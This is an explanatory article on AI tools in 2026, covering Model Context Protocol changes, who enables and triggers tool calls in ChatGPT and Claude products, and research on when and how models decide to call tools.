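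The release announcement claims that handles work better than hidden sessions, but gives no measurements. Handles also add a possible error. If a conversation involves two baskets, the model can send the wrong basket's ID, and the server cannot detect the mistake.

If a server requires sign-in, the specification recommends that it check on every call that the user has access to the basket, so that having the handle is not enough to get in. If the server has no sign-in, anyone who obtains the handle can use it, so it should be long, random and valid only for a limited time.

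### Questions in the middle of a call

The `move_meeting` tool from the first section fails if there are two meetings on the day. A more helpful server could ask the user which one to move. It would answer the call like this:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 3,
  "result": {
    "resultType": "input_required",
    "inputRequests": {
      "which_meeting": {
        "method": "elicitation/create",
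        "params": {
          "mode": "form",
          "message": "You have two meetings on 8 October. Which one should move?",
          "requestedSchema": {
            "type": "object",
            "properties": {
              "meeting": {
                "type": "string",
                "enum": ["Budget review", "Team lunch"]
              }
            },
            "required": ["meeting"]
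          }
        }
      }
    },
    "requestState": "eyJkYXkiOiIyMDI2LTEwLTA4In0"
  }
}
```

The host shows the user a form with the two choices. It then repeats the original call under a new `id`, adding the user's answer and an exact copy of `requestState`. The server uses these to move the meeting.

The `requestState` field holds the information the server needs to continue the call. Because the host returns it with the user's answer, the server doesn't need to keep a record of the call while it waits, and a different copy of the server can finish the job. But the server does not control the host, so Model Context Protocol's *Multi Round-Trip Requests* requires servers to treat the returned information as if an attacker had written it. If the information affects what someone is allowed to do, the server has to protect it with a cryptographic check that reveals any change. This check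 does not stop a host from sending the same valid information twice, so a server that redeems a voucher, for instance, still has to record that it has done so.

Previously, a server sent its question as a separate request, but now it can only ask while it is handling a call. The Agentic AI Foundation points out that every such question therefore traces back to something a user or an agent started. A server also cannot send a form to a host that has not declared support for forms, and it cannot assume that it will get an answer.

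Supabase, a database company, intends to use these questions to have users confirm the cost of a new project or a query that would delete data. This should catch some of the model's mistakes, but it doesn't protect users from a dishonest developer, who can leave the questions out of the server. An approval prompt is different because it comes from the host.

### Signing in with OAuth

Unlike the weather server, which can answer requests from anyone, a calendar server has to identify whose calendar to change. Remote MCP servers handle this with OAuth, the standard behind the pages where users decide whether one application may access their account in another.

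The host opens a sign-in page in the user's browser. The page belongs to an authorisation server, the system that grants access to the calendar service. The user signs in there and approves the access, so the host never receives the password. The browser then passes the host a temporary code, which the host exchanges for an access token. From then on, the host attaches the token to each request it sends to the calendar server.

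A server may also use the token to list only the tools that the user's permissions cover. If the user granted read-only access, the list the model receives might not include `move_meeting`.

The 2026-07-28 revision makes several changes to this process. One addresses an attack on hosts that deal with many authorisation servers, in which a malicious server tricks the host into handing over a code that an honest one issued. Authorisation servers should now identify themselves when they return a code. According to the changelog, the host must check that identity before using the code, but only if it is present, so an authorisation server that leaves it out remains exposed. Hosts must also store their own identifying credentials separately for each authorisation server and never reuse one server's credentials with another.

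The way a host identifies itself to an unfamiliar authorisation server has also changed. Until now, the host could register automatically with each server and receive a new ID, a method called Dynamic Client Registration. The preferred method is now a Client ID Metadata Document, a description of the host that its developer publishes on the web and any authorisation server can look up.

### Features on the way out

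Model Context Protocol's *Deprecated Features* lists the parts of the protocol that new software should avoid. These are the main ones:

| Feature | What it does | Replacement | Earliest removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roots | Lets a host tell a server which folders to work in | Tool arguments, resource addresses or server settings | First revision from 28 July 2027 |
| Sampling | Lets a server ask the host's model to generate text | A direct connection from the server to a model provider | First revision from 28 July 2027 |
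| Logging | Sends a server's log messages to the host | Ordinary error output or OpenTelemetry, a monitoring standard | First revision from 28 July 2027 |
| Dynamic Client Registration | Registers a host with each authorisation server | Client ID Metadata Documents | First revision from 28 July 2027 |
| HTTP+SSE | An older way to reach remote servers | Streamable HTTP | Three months after the new deprecation policy becomes final |

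The release announcement promises a longer period, one year, for the last item. Developers who still depend on HTTP+SSE would be wise to plan for the shorter period.

Sampling is probably the biggest loss. As noze's *MCP 2026-07-28* explains, it let a server use the model the user had already set up. A server that needs a model will now have to arrange its own access, which someone has to pay for.

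Officially, the deprecated features still work, but some existing servers already need changes. The Model Context Protocol software for Python gives an error if a server sends a sampling or roots request directly over a 2026-07-28 connection, because servers can no longer start requests. The developer has to change the server so that it returns the request as part of a result, as with the question about the two meetings.

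This revision introduced a rule that deprecated features normally remain for at least twelve months. As an example of earlier practice, the Model Context Protocol proposal for the rule cites a way to send several messages together, which the maintainers added in March 2025 and removed in June without a warning period.

### Who runs MCP, and how many people use it

MCP now belongs to the Agentic AI Foundation, and Anthropic no longer governs it alone. The foundation is part of the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts many open-source projects. According to noze, the 2026-07-28 revision is the first published under the new arrangement. Anyone who wants to change the protocol writes a formal proposal and needs a sponsor for it, and core maintainers decide matters such as when to remove a deprecated feature.

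The protocol's founders still have a lot of influence. David Soria Parra, one of its two inventors, manages its releases with Den Delimarsky. Model Context Protocol's *21 posts tagged mcp* (2026) records that Luca Chang is joining them for the next version.

According to the release announcement of 28 July 2026, the main official software kits for building MCP hosts and servers were being downloaded close to half a billion times a month. The kits for Python and TypeScript had each passed a billion total downloads. These figures show that a great many developers' systems use the protocol, but like Stein's download counts, they include repeat downloads, because automated systems often download the same kit again every time they rebuild a program.

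In the same announcement, the director of AI strategy at Honeycomb, which makes software for monitoring other software, reported that agents now make nearly 20% of all monthly interactive queries on its service. This figure is closer to actual use, but it is the company's own count, given in a promotional quotation, and its customers are mostly developers.

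## Who switches a tool on, and who triggers each call?

User-enabled add-ons and background servers differ mainly in who sets them up and how much the user notices. The user picks an add-on from a directory and installs it. A developer or administrator usually sets up a background server, and the person typing a request may not know it exists. With either one, the model usually writes the call itself when a tool seems likely to help.

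People often confuse who makes a tool available to the assistant with who starts a particular call. With the ChatGPT plugins of 2023, the user chose which plugins to enable, and the model decided when to call them.

The table combines the two questions, with a feature of a current product or protocol in each filled cell.

| Who made the tool available | The user starts it | The model starts it | The host starts it |
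|---|---|---|---|
| The user | Typing `@` and the name of an installed ChatGPT plugin | ChatGPT uses an installed plugin because it fits the request | A ChatGPT task runs when an email arrives in Gmail |
| An administrator | A student types `@` and the name of the College Student plugin, which the college installed | Claude loads a skill from a plugin that the organisation requires | A required plugin's hook runs in Claude Code |
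| A developer | The user picks a command from a menu, supplied as a prompt by an MCP server | Claude Code calls a tool on a server listed in the project's `.mcp.json` file | A Claude Code hook calls a security scanner after every file edit |
| An agent | Typing `@` and the name of a plugin that ChatGPT has just built and installed | ChatGPT uses that plugin when it fits a later request | |

The last column includes hooks, which can make one specific call without involving the model. It also includes schedules and outside events, which only start a run, after which the model chooses the calls as usual.

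### Who makes a tool available

A user who installs a plugin from Claude's directory also gets its future versions, because Anthropic delivers updates automatically without asking the user to accept them. Company administrators have more control in ChatGPT. For many apps, they can decide in advance whether to enable all the actions an app gains later, only those that read data, or none, according to OpenAI's *Admin controls, security, and compliance for plugins and apps*.

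Administrators can also make the choice for everyone in an organization. Anthropic's *Manage plugins for your organization* describes four settings for each plugin: "Not available", "Available to install", "Installed by default" and "Required". Members can turn off a plugin installed by default, but they can't turn off or remove a required one. The same rules apply in Claude Code, where a plugin's hooks and servers run on the member's own computer, so Anthropic advises administrators to review the hooks before making a plugin required.

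Enterprise administrators can choose different plugin settings for different groups. If someone belongs to two groups, the more permissive setting applies, and "Required" counts as the most permissive. So if a company requires a plugin for its sales team and hides it from contractors, a contractor on the sales team gets the plugin and can't remove it. Anthropic says it designed these groups to give teams the tools they need, not as a security boundary.

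ChatGPT's equivalent setting, "Installed", adds a plugin automatically for a whole workspace or for a particular role. OpenAI recommends this setting to colleges for its College Educator and College Student plugins, which staff and students then call with an `@` mention. However, if a plugin contains only skills and an administrator has enabled it for the workspace, other eligible members can still use it even when their role shows "Disabled".

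An employee who finds a plugin already installed may still have to sign in to the service behind it. In ChatGPT, the administrator may also have blocked the plugin's app through a separate setting.

In a coding agent, a developer can add a server with one command. Anthropic's *Connect Claude Code to tools via MCP* also describes how to share a server by listing it in a `.mcp.json` file inside the project. Everyone who copies the project gets the entry, but Claude Code marks the server "Pending approval" until they accept it. A project can also include settings that approve its own servers, but Claude Code ignores these until the user confirms that they trust the folder. This prevents a stranger's project from connecting its own server as soon as someone opens it.

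GitHub has a similar order of priority for Copilot. A project can enable plugins by default, but it can't enable one that the company has blocked.

The agent's row in the table is the least clear-cut. According to OpenAI, when someone asks ChatGPT's Plugin Creator to build a plugin, one that runs locally installs automatically and may not show the usual card with an "Install" button. The user asked for the plugin, so the agent did not act entirely on its own initiative. A coding agent that can run shell commands could go further and run the same command as the developer, and it might pick a server that nobody maintains any more.

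The empty cell is for a tool that an agent installs and a hook or schedule then triggers. ChatGPT can use plugins in scheduled tasks, so this may be technically possible.

### Who starts a call

An `@` mention in ChatGPT or a slash command in Claude lets the user make only part of the decision. If someone types `@Slack`, they choose the plugin, but the model decides which of its tools to call and writes the arguments. Without a mention, the model also decides whether to use the plugin.

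A hook takes the whole decision away from the model, and Anthropic offers hooks for actions that must happen every time. Most hooks run a command on the computer, but one type calls a tool on an MCP server. Here is an invented example, in the format given in Anthropic's *Hooks reference*:

```json
{
  "hooks": {
    "PostToolUse": [
      {
        "matcher": "mcp__calendar__move_meeting",
        "hooks": [
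          {
            "type": "mcp_tool",
            "server": "room_booking",
            "tool": "release_room",
            "input": {"date": "${tool_input.current_date}"}
          }
        ]
      }
    ]
  }
}
```

After the model's call to the `move_meeting` tool from the earlier examples succeeds, Claude Code copies the old date from the model's arguments and calls `release_room` on a second server to cancel the room booking for that day. The model doesn't write this second call. If `release_room` returns an error, Claude Code continues anyway, so the meeting can move while the old room stays booked.

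The model can also switch a hook on indirectly, by loading a skill that contains one. Once a skill is invoked, its hooks stay active for the rest of the session. If the model loads a skill for one request, the skill's hooks would also run during later, unrelated requests.

Schedules and outside events can start a run when nobody has typed anything. ChatGPT gained scheduled tasks in January 2025, as Dyos (2025) reported in *You can now schedule ChatGPT to perform actions in the future*. It now also has event-triggered tasks, which respond to activity in Gmail, Slack or GitHub. OpenAI's *Scheduled tasks in ChatGPT* limits a user's event-triggered tasks to a combined 30 runs an hour and 720 a day. A busy inbox could therefore start hundreds of runs a day from a single instruction.

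Anthropic's version for coding is the routine, a saved prompt with a set of code repositories and connectors. *Introducing routines in Claude Code* (2026) announced it as a research preview in April. A routine can start on a schedule, after an event on GitHub, or when another program sends it a web request. For example, a monitoring system could start one when errors pass a certain level, and Claude would look for the cause and propose a fix.

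Users don't always create these tasks themselves. Connecting a financial account to ChatGPT may add a task called "Weekly finances update". OpenAI's help page includes the question "Why did I receive a Weekly finances update I did not create?" and explains how to pause or delete the task. The user connected the account, but OpenAI decided that ChatGPT would read from it every week.

### One request in four setups

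Suppose a company's customers post their complaints in a Slack channel, and an employee wants the assistant to "summarise this week's customer complaints".

With a 2023 ChatGPT plugin, the employee enables Slack at the start of the conversation and types the request. ChatGPT decides whether to call the plugin, then writes an answer. Because the employee chose Slack, they know where the complaints should have come from and can be suspicious if the answer looks too general. The sign-in method in the plugin's manifest determines whose account ChatGPT uses. For private company messages, it would presumably be the employee's own.

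**An installed 2026 plugin.** The employee or an administrator may have installed the Slack plugin months ago. The employee types the same sentence and chooses nothing else. ChatGPT uses the plugin because it fits the request, and the employee sees the summary, perhaps after an approval prompt.

ChatGPT apps can use either the employee's own account or a connection an administrator has set up for the workspace. With individual accounts, two colleagues can send the same request and get different summaries, because ChatGPT can only read what each of them has permission to see. Someone without access to the channel for the largest customers would get a summary that leaves out those customers' complaints, possibly without any sign that it is incomplete.

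**A server in a coding agent.** A developer at the company connects Claude Code to a server that can search the complaints:

```bash
claude mcp add --transport http complaints https://mcp.example.com/mcp
```

She then asks for the summary in her terminal, and Claude calls the server's search tool. She can check the connection with the command `/mcp`, which lists each server and how many tools it offers. If she signs in to the server herself, it uses her account. If she gives Claude Code an access key instead, the server uses the key's account, which the whole team may share.

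The developer typed the server's address herself, so she probably knows more about the connection than the employee who found a plugin already installed. The term "background server" therefore describes her setup poorly. It fits her colleagues' setup better, because if she shares the server through `.mcp.json`, each of them approves it once, and Claude can then call it whenever a request seems to need it.

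**A scheduled task.** The employee asks ChatGPT to prepare the summary every Friday at 4 p.m. OpenAI recommends running the task in an ordinary chat first and scheduling it once the result looks right. Nobody has to be present when the scheduled task runs. ChatGPT reads Slack through the employee's connected account, sends a notification, and keeps the results on the "Scheduled" page.

If the task also emails the summary to a manager, ChatGPT may need the employee's approval for that step. If it does, it pauses until the employee responds, so the manager may not get the email until Monday. If the employee shares the task with a colleague, the colleague gets a copy of the instructions and the schedule but not the Slack connection. The copy runs with the colleague's account.

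A new Claude routine includes all of the user's connectors by default. During a run, Claude can use every tool they offer, including those that change data, without asking for permission. An employee who wants only a summary of Slack messages would therefore have to remove the calendar, the customer database and any other connectors. If the routine posts its summary in Slack, the message appears under the employee's name.

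A routine can also fail without an obvious warning. The list of past runs shows a green status whenever the session starts and ends without an infrastructure error, even if Claude didn't complete the task. If the Slack tools were missing on Friday, the run could still show green, and the employee would have to open the transcript to find out why there was no summary.

### How far the old contrast holds

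Plugins and tool servers no longer differ in that users enable one while the other works in the background, although some products still fit that description. The two categories can overlap because "plugin" refers to how a set of features is packaged and installed, and "server" refers to how the assistant's calls are carried out. The Slack plugin can be both, if the user installs it from a directory and its connector sends the calls to an MCP server.

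The same server can reach an assistant by either route. Anthropic's directory lists connectors for ordinary Claude users, and a developer can add any remote server from that directory to Claude Code by hand. Whichever route is used, the model, a hook or a schedule can start the calls.

The bigger change for users is that the model may call a tool long after they enable it. In 2023, they enabled a plugin for the conversation they were about to have. Now an installed plugin can go unused for months before the model calls it, and a scheduled task can call it every week after the user has forgotten setting up the task. Users are then less likely to remember which accounts the assistant can reach.

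The route still affects some technical details, such as the tool's name in Claude Code. If a developer adds a calendar server by hand, its `move_meeting` tool is called `mcp__calendar__move_meeting`. If the same server comes inside the `meeting-helper` plugin, the tool is called `mcp__plugin_meeting-helper_calendar__move_meeting`. The hook above matches the first name, so if the company switched to the plugin without updating the hook, Claude would still move meetings but Claude Code would no longer release the rooms.

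## How does a model decide whether to call a tool?

A language model chooses whether to call a tool the same way it chooses any other word. Each time it starts writing, it begins either a tool call or ordinary prose, and no separate part of the model makes that decision. Training, instructions and the host's settings all influence the choice. In tests from 2026, models often called tools for questions they could answer without them, and often failed to call tools that would have helped.

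### The choice at each step

A model generates text one token at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Suppose a user asks, "What is 17 × 23?" and the host offers a calculator. The output could start with the token that opens a tool call, with "The", or with the digits of the answer. If the tool-call token comes first, the model writes the rest of the call. Otherwise it writes an answer, which may be wrong.

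The probability of that first token roughly measures how close the model is to using the tool, and Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) used it this way in one experiment in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*. But the choice can also come later in the output. A model may write "I'll check the forecast" and then begin the call, or write the sentence and never make the call. When the researchers asked two of Meta's Llama models to reason about whether they needed a tool before acting, the models wrote about calling one but almost never produced a valid call.

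In the agent loop, the model decides again after every result whether to call a tool. In the Leeds example, it could have stopped after reading the forecast and told the user to expect rain, without moving the meeting.

### What training rewards

Toolformer, the 2023 system described earlier, learned only from calls whose results helped it predict the following text. Many newer models learn tool use through reinforcement learning instead. The model attempts many problems, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the behaviour that led to correct answers more likely.

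If the training reward depends only on the final answer, a correct solution with five unnecessary tool calls gets the same reward as one with none. Zeng, You and colleagues (2026) found in *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* that the number of rounds of tool calls rose 65% during training with such a reward.

They then trained models with a reward that also took efficiency into account and relied on many attempts at each problem to estimate what the model could do. On mathematics benchmarks, rounds of tool calls fell by 66.7% for a model with 7 billion parameters and by 60.7% for one with 32 billion, while accuracy stayed about the same. Changing the reward changed the behaviour, so the original reward probably causes at least part of the overuse.

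The same paper also compares existing models, but this evidence is weaker. On simple problems, four models that had learned tool use from rewards averaged 1.42 calls per problem, against 0.86 for six ordinary open models. But one of the four, ReTool-32B, averaged 3.09, and the other three averaged 0.87, almost the same as the ordinary models.

Zeng and colleagues also tried training on pairs of solutions. The preferred solution in each pair reached the right answer with few tool calls, and the other used too many. This cut tool use by 82.8% in a 32-billion-parameter model, and accuracy rose by 3%.

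### Instructions and settings

Developers who can't retrain a model can still tell it when to use tools, in the system instructions or in a tool's description. To test how well such instructions work, Sun and colleagues built a benchmark with 18 environments, each a family of similar tasks with its own tools. Fifteen pose a single problem, and three require three steps, with each answer feeding into the next step. The environments fall into three groups, and their tasks come in easy, medium and hard versions.

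| What the model has to judge | Easy task | Hard task |
|---|---|---|
| Can it do this calculation? | 20 + 20 | Multiplying two numbers in the billions |
| Does it have this fact? | The capital of France | A detail about an invented organisation |
| Can it follow these steps without a mistake? | The output of one line of code | The output of a program that loops dozens of times |

The researchers tested six open models, with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters, under five instructions that ranged from "tool use is mandatory" to "do not use any tools". With no particular instruction, Qwen3-14B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, made 2,211 calls on the 2,250 single-step tasks and got 93.7% right. Telling it to use tools "only if necessary" changed almost nothing. Telling it that tools were expensive and to use them sparingly cut the calls to 1,020, but accuracy fell to 77.3% because the model also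 dropped calls it needed.

The trade-off varied by model, though the paper's discussion gives the impression that it was universal. The same instruction to use tools sparingly cut Llama-3.3-70B's calls by about a fifth, and its accuracy rose from 83.1% to 84.2%. Llama-3.1-8B also improved slightly, and Qwen3-32B lost less than one percentage point. The large losses came from the other three models, so a developer would have to test the instruction on the model they plan to use.

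Asking the model to reason about the decision first also had mixed results. It cut Qwen3-14B's calls by 28% and its accuracy by only 1.7 points. But it nearly eliminated valid calls from the two Llama models, and the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B fell from 79.5% to 31.2%.

Telling a model not to use tools does not reliably stop it. Qwen3-32B made 451 calls after being told not to make any. A host that wants to prevent calls can leave the tool definitions out of the model's input and refuse to run any call that appears anyway.

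The host can also force a call. In *To Call or Not to Call*, Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested every question under three settings, which forbade the tool, required it, or left the choice to the model. For Google's Gemma 3, they wrote the host code themselves. The model had to fill in a field stating whether it needed the tool, and under the "required" setting, the host changed any "no" to "yes" and searched with the original question.

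Forcing a tool call makes sense for a task that always needs one, such as looking up an order number. In a general chat, a host that required a search for every message would cause unnecessary searches, such as when the user writes "Thanks".

### Need, utility and affordability

To judge whether a model chose well, researchers need to know what would have happened if it had chosen differently. Wu and colleagues measure this in the two settings where the model has no choice. Let *s*ₙₒ(*x*) be the model's score on question *x* without the tool, and *s*ₜₒₒₗ(*x*) its score when it must use the tool, both between 0 and 1.

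The model needs the tool if *s*ₙₒ(*x*) falls below some acceptable level. The utility of the tool is the difference between the two scores:

Δ(*x*) = *s*ₜₒₒₗ(*x*) − *s*ₙₒ(*x*)

Because no score can exceed 1, Δ(*x*) can be at most 1 − *s*ₙₒ(*x*). If the model's answer is already perfect without the tool, calling the tool can only leave the score unchanged or lower it. Need depends only on the model and the question, whereas utility also depends on what the tool returns and how the model uses it.

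Affordability concerns which calls to make when calls cost money or take time. With a budget of *K* calls, the best plan is to make the calls with the *K* largest positive values of Δ, or all the calls with positive Δ if there are fewer than *K*.

Here is an invented example with five questions and a budget of two searches:

| Question | Score without search | Score with search | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
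| A | 1.0 | 0.6 | −0.4 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.6 | +0.1 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.9 | +0.7 |
| D | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| E | 0.5 | 0.9 | +0.4 |

If 0.9 is the acceptable level, the model needs help with every question except A, but searching doesn't help with D, perhaps because the web has no information on it. The best plan is to search for C and E, which gains 1.1 points. A model that took the questions in order would use up its budget searching for A and B and lose 0.3 points.

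### Searching for 500 real topics

In their main test, Wu and colleagues took 500 names and terms from real ChatGPT conversations and asked models to write a paragraph about each. Only 262 had a Wikipedia page. OpenAI's GPT-4o then split each paragraph into claims and checked them on the web. A model's score was the share of its claims that were correct. The table gives the scores for five of the seven models and, in brackets, the percentage of topics each one searched for.

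| Model | Never searching | Always searching | Deciding for itself | Best choices in hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.85 (32%) | 0.94 (39%) |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.72 (30%) | 0.81 (61%) |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.80 (56%) | 0.88 (51%) |
| Mistral 3.1 24B | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.70 (0%) | 0.88 (51%) |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.70 (100%) | 0.83 (57%) |

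GPT-OSS-120B, the larger of OpenAI's gpt-oss models, chose fairly well when to search. It gained 0.11 of the 0.15 points that searching every time would have gained, with less than a third of the searches. Its main fault was searching too rarely. When the researchers repeated the test with Perplexity's search engine instead, the model searched on 144 topics. Searching improved 79 of those answers, but it would also have improved 94 answers that the model wrote without searching.

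On average, searching barely improved GPT-5.5's answers, because it made some better and others worse. When the model decided for itself whether to search, it did no better than if it had never searched.

The hindsight column overstates how much a model could improve. It takes the higher of two scores for each topic, so it also counts random differences between the two runs as gains. For example, if a model scored 0.8 and then 0.9 on one topic, and 0.9 and then 0.8 on another, its hindsight score would be 0.9 on both even if the search had no effect. This matters most for GPT-5.5, which the researchers had to run with more randomness than the other models. Some of the difference between 0.85 and 0.94 is probably noise.

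To see how often searching helped, the researchers sorted GPT-OSS-120B's answers by score into low (up to 0.1), middle, and high (0.9 or above) groups. Forced searches moved 154 of the 500 answers into a higher group, left 290 in the same group and moved 56 into a lower one. Of the 56 that dropped, 48 were among the 150 answers that scored high without a search. Many of the 290 also had smaller score changes within the wide middle group, so searching changed the scores of more than 42% of the answers.

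One of the harmful searches was for "Sky Blue". Without searching, GPT-OSS-120B described the colour, and every claim was correct. The search results were mostly about Coventry City, an English football club nicknamed the Sky Blues, and with them the model wrote about football and scored 0.58. The results matched the search words, but probably not what most people would mean by them.

The scoring checks whether claims are true but not whether they concern the right thing, so an error-free description of the football club would have scored 1. A model that admits it doesn't recognise a name scores 0, the same as one that makes everything up, because its answer contains no checkable claims. This probably overstates how much searching helps cautious models.

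In two tests, models scored lower when they always searched than when they never did, and highest when they decided for themselves. On 500 factual questions based on real user requests, GPT-OSS-120B scored 0.53 without searching, 0.45 when forced to search, and 0.57 when it could choose. On 314 short questions with definite answers, such as where the singer Usher was born, GPT-5.5 scored 0.65 without searching, 0.57 when forced to search, and 0.66 when it could choose.

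Wu and colleagues found that models were bad at keeping to a budget. They gave the models an imaginary $10,000, told them the price of a search, and in one version also told them how many searches they had left. Most models searched less as the price rose but still overspent. When they had to work out the remaining number themselves, none controlled their spending. A host that wants to limit calls should therefore count them itself and stop running them at the limit.

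### Too many calls, and too few

The evidence that models overuse tools is clearest on easy tasks. In the benchmark by Sun and colleagues, Llama-3.3-70B made 1,482 calls on the 750 easy single-step tasks, although it could solve about three quarters of easy tasks without tools. Sun and colleagues also cite the 864 calls that Qwen3-1.7B made on the same tasks, but this is a poor example of overuse because that model could solve only 37% of easy tasks without tools.

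Models also call tools that have nothing to do with the question. When Zeng and colleagues offered only irrelevant tools, leading commercial models called one about 20% of the time, and open models about 37%.

The same researchers tested several more capable models on school-level word problems. On problems each model usually solved without tools, offering tools lowered GPT-5.2's accuracy from 99.3% to 95.0% and Gemini 3 Pro Preview's from 98.0% to 86.5%. Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy rose slightly, from 71.0% to 72.8%.

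The calls probably don't explain all of this. GPT-5.2 made only 0.10 calls per problem, so for calls alone to lower its score by 4.3 points, more than 40% of the problems with a call would have had to turn from right to wrong. The researchers also sorted the problems by the models' scores without tools. A problem that a model got right by luck in those runs would land in the simple group, and its score would tend to fall in a second test even if nothing had changed.

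Whether a call is excessive also depends on the tool's price and speed. GPT-5.5 used a calculator for 66% of one set of multiplication problems, although it got 99% of them right without one. With the calculator it got all of them right. The calculator was free, so most people would accept the extra calls. They might not accept extra calls to a paid search service that takes several seconds to respond.

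It is harder for users to notice when a model calls tools too rarely, because a confident answer from memory looks like any other answer. Mistral's model searched for none of the 500 topics, although searching every time would have raised its score from 0.70 to 0.83. Zeng and colleagues found that Gemini 3 and Qwen3-8B often called no tool on the mathematics problems they almost always got wrong. Llama-3.1-8B made 1,005 calls on 450 three-step tasks and solved 40.2% of them. When Sun and colleagues steered it towards tools on tasks that seemed to need them, it made 1,361 calls and solved 60.2%.

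In *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026) measured how often four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters called a tool they didn't need or failed to call one they did. The researchers ran each question ten times without tools and counted a tool as necessary if the model failed even once. By this measure, the models chose wrongly on 26.5% to 54.0% of arithmetic problems and on 30.8% to 41.8% of the questions in TruthfulQA, a test of factual reliability.

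| Model | Arithmetic: needed a tool, didn't call | Arithmetic: called without needing to | TruthfulQA: needed a tool, didn't call | TruthfulQA: called without needing to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 3.5% | 38.2% | 17.9% | 13.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 14.5% | 12.0% | 18.7% | 23.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 30.1% | 8.4% | 15.9% | 14.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 39.0% | 15.0% | 20.1% | 12.7% |

The strict definition makes underuse look worse than it is. A model that gets a question right nine times out of ten without a tool still counts as needing one, but a user might reasonably prefer the quick answer.

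Two of these studies tested Llama-3.1-8B and got opposite results. In the tests by Sun and colleagues, it made 3,708 calls on 2,250 single-step tasks, well over one per task. In the arithmetic test by Cheng and colleagues, it called the calculator for only 19% of the problems. The tasks, tools and instructions differed, so a model may overuse tools in one application but not in another.

None of these studies tested a model newer than an April 2026 version of GPT-5.5. They also only tested tools that return information or compute something, like `get_forecast`, and not tools that change something, like `move_meeting`. The model always needs the tool to move a meeting, and the harder judgement is whether to move it at all.

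### Reading need from inside the model

While a model processes a prompt, it produces long lists of numbers called hidden states, from which it computes the next token. Sun and colleagues tested whether these numbers contain information about whether the model needs a tool. They first had each model attempt every task without tools and labelled the tasks it failed as needing one. They then took the hidden states *h* at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything, and trained a simple classifier, known as a linear probe, to predict the label:

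*p* = σ(*w* · *h* + *b*)

Training sets the weights *w* and the constant *b*, and σ converts the sum into a probability between 0 and 1.

The probe predicted well whether a task needed a tool in all six models, with an AUROC of 0.89 to 0.96. AUROC is the chance that the probe scores a random task that needs a tool higher than a random task that doesn't, so guessing would give 0.5.

A method called Probe-and-Prefill uses the prediction to steer the model. If *p* is below a threshold, the software starts the model's answer with "I can solve this directly without using a tool." If *p* is above the threshold, the answer starts with "I need to use a tool for this question." The model continues from there and can still do the opposite. Raising the threshold steers more tasks away from tools.

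On average, this cut tool calls by 38% and lowered accuracy by 1.7 percentage points. The effect differed widely between models. Accuracy fell 9.8 points for Llama-3.1-8B and rose 5.2 points for Llama-3.3-70B. The Llama models often ignored the added sentence. The method also requires access to the model's hidden states, which developers who use a commercial model through an API normally don't have.

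The paper's title claims that models "already know" when to call tools. Cheng and colleagues found some support for this. They trained one probe to predict whether a tool was needed and another to predict whether the model would call one. In the last layers, the two probes relied on nearly unrelated patterns in the hidden states. In most mismatches between need and action, the hidden states correctly indicated whether a tool was needed but the model acted differently, which the researchers call a "knowing-doing gap".

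"Know" is still a strong word for this. A successful probe shows that researchers can extract the information using labelled examples, but not that the model uses it or could use it without the probe. The labels also record only whether the model failed without tools, so a probe could do well by learning which tasks look difficult. In this benchmark, many hard tasks look different from easy ones because they contain huge numbers or invented names.

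Sun and colleagues checked this by training a second probe only to tell easy tasks from hard ones. At one comparable setting, the original probe gave 84.8% accuracy with 0.456 calls per task, while the difficulty probe gave 82.2% with 0.469 calls. The original did only slightly better, and the researchers acknowledge that they haven't ruled out such surface cues. But the original probe also worked within each difficulty level, with an AUROC of at least 0.83, so it can't have relied only on the difference between easy and hard tasks.

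The signal was also weaker on other questions. When the researchers applied the probe for one model, Qwen3-4B, to six public question sets without retraining it, its AUROC fell to between 0.67 and 0.80. Cheng and colleagues likewise found that the need for a tool was harder to detect on TruthfulQA than on arithmetic.

Asking the model whether it could solve the task without tools worked nearly as well as the probe. With Qwen3-4B and about 0.76 calls per task, asking reached 87.1% accuracy and the probe reached 90.4%. The evidence probably shows only that small and medium-sized open models carry a usable signal of when they will fail. These studies have not shown the same for the largest commercial models.

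Predicting failure was nearly enough in this benchmark because its tools return the correct result when the model calls them properly, which a web search often doesn't. Wu and colleagues trained separate classifiers for need and utility on the hidden states of their six open models, and utility was usually harder to predict. For GPT-OSS-120B on the 500 topics, the AUROC was 0.78 for need and 0.69 for utility. Also giving the classifier the tool's description did not reliably help, which makes sense because no one could tell from a description of web search that a search for "Sky Blue" will return a football club.

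A host that relies on need alone can therefore make the results worse. On the 500 questions based on real user requests, where forced searching had hurt GPT-OSS-120B, the researchers used their need classifier to decide when the model should search. The share of questions it searched on rose from 38% to 68%, and its score fell from 0.57 to 0.50.

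## How does a model pick one tool among many?

A model picks a tool by matching the request against the names, descriptions and argument formats in its input. For most tools, it has no other information before the first call, so a vague or poor definition can lead it to pick the wrong tool or ignore a good one. Long lists of tools also take up a lot of the model's input, so many hosts now show it only a few definitions at a time.

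### How a definition guides the choice

Suppose a calendar service offers two tools that change entries, and their definitions overlap. The table shows the originals and a rewrite.

| What the tool does | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Moves a meeting and emails the guests | `move_meeting`: "Changes a calendar entry." | `move_meeting`: "Moves a meeting that has guests to another day and emails them the new date. For entries without guests, use `update_private_entry`." |
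| Changes an entry that only the user can see | `update_event`: "Updates calendar events." | `update_private_entry`: "Changes the date or title of an entry without guests, such as a reminder. Sends no emails. For meetings with guests, use `move_meeting`." |

With the original definitions, a model asked to "Update the budget review to Friday" could easily call `update_event`. This would change the entry only in the user's own calendar, so the guests would turn up on the old day. The new descriptions specify when to use each tool, whether it sends emails, and which tool is the alternative.

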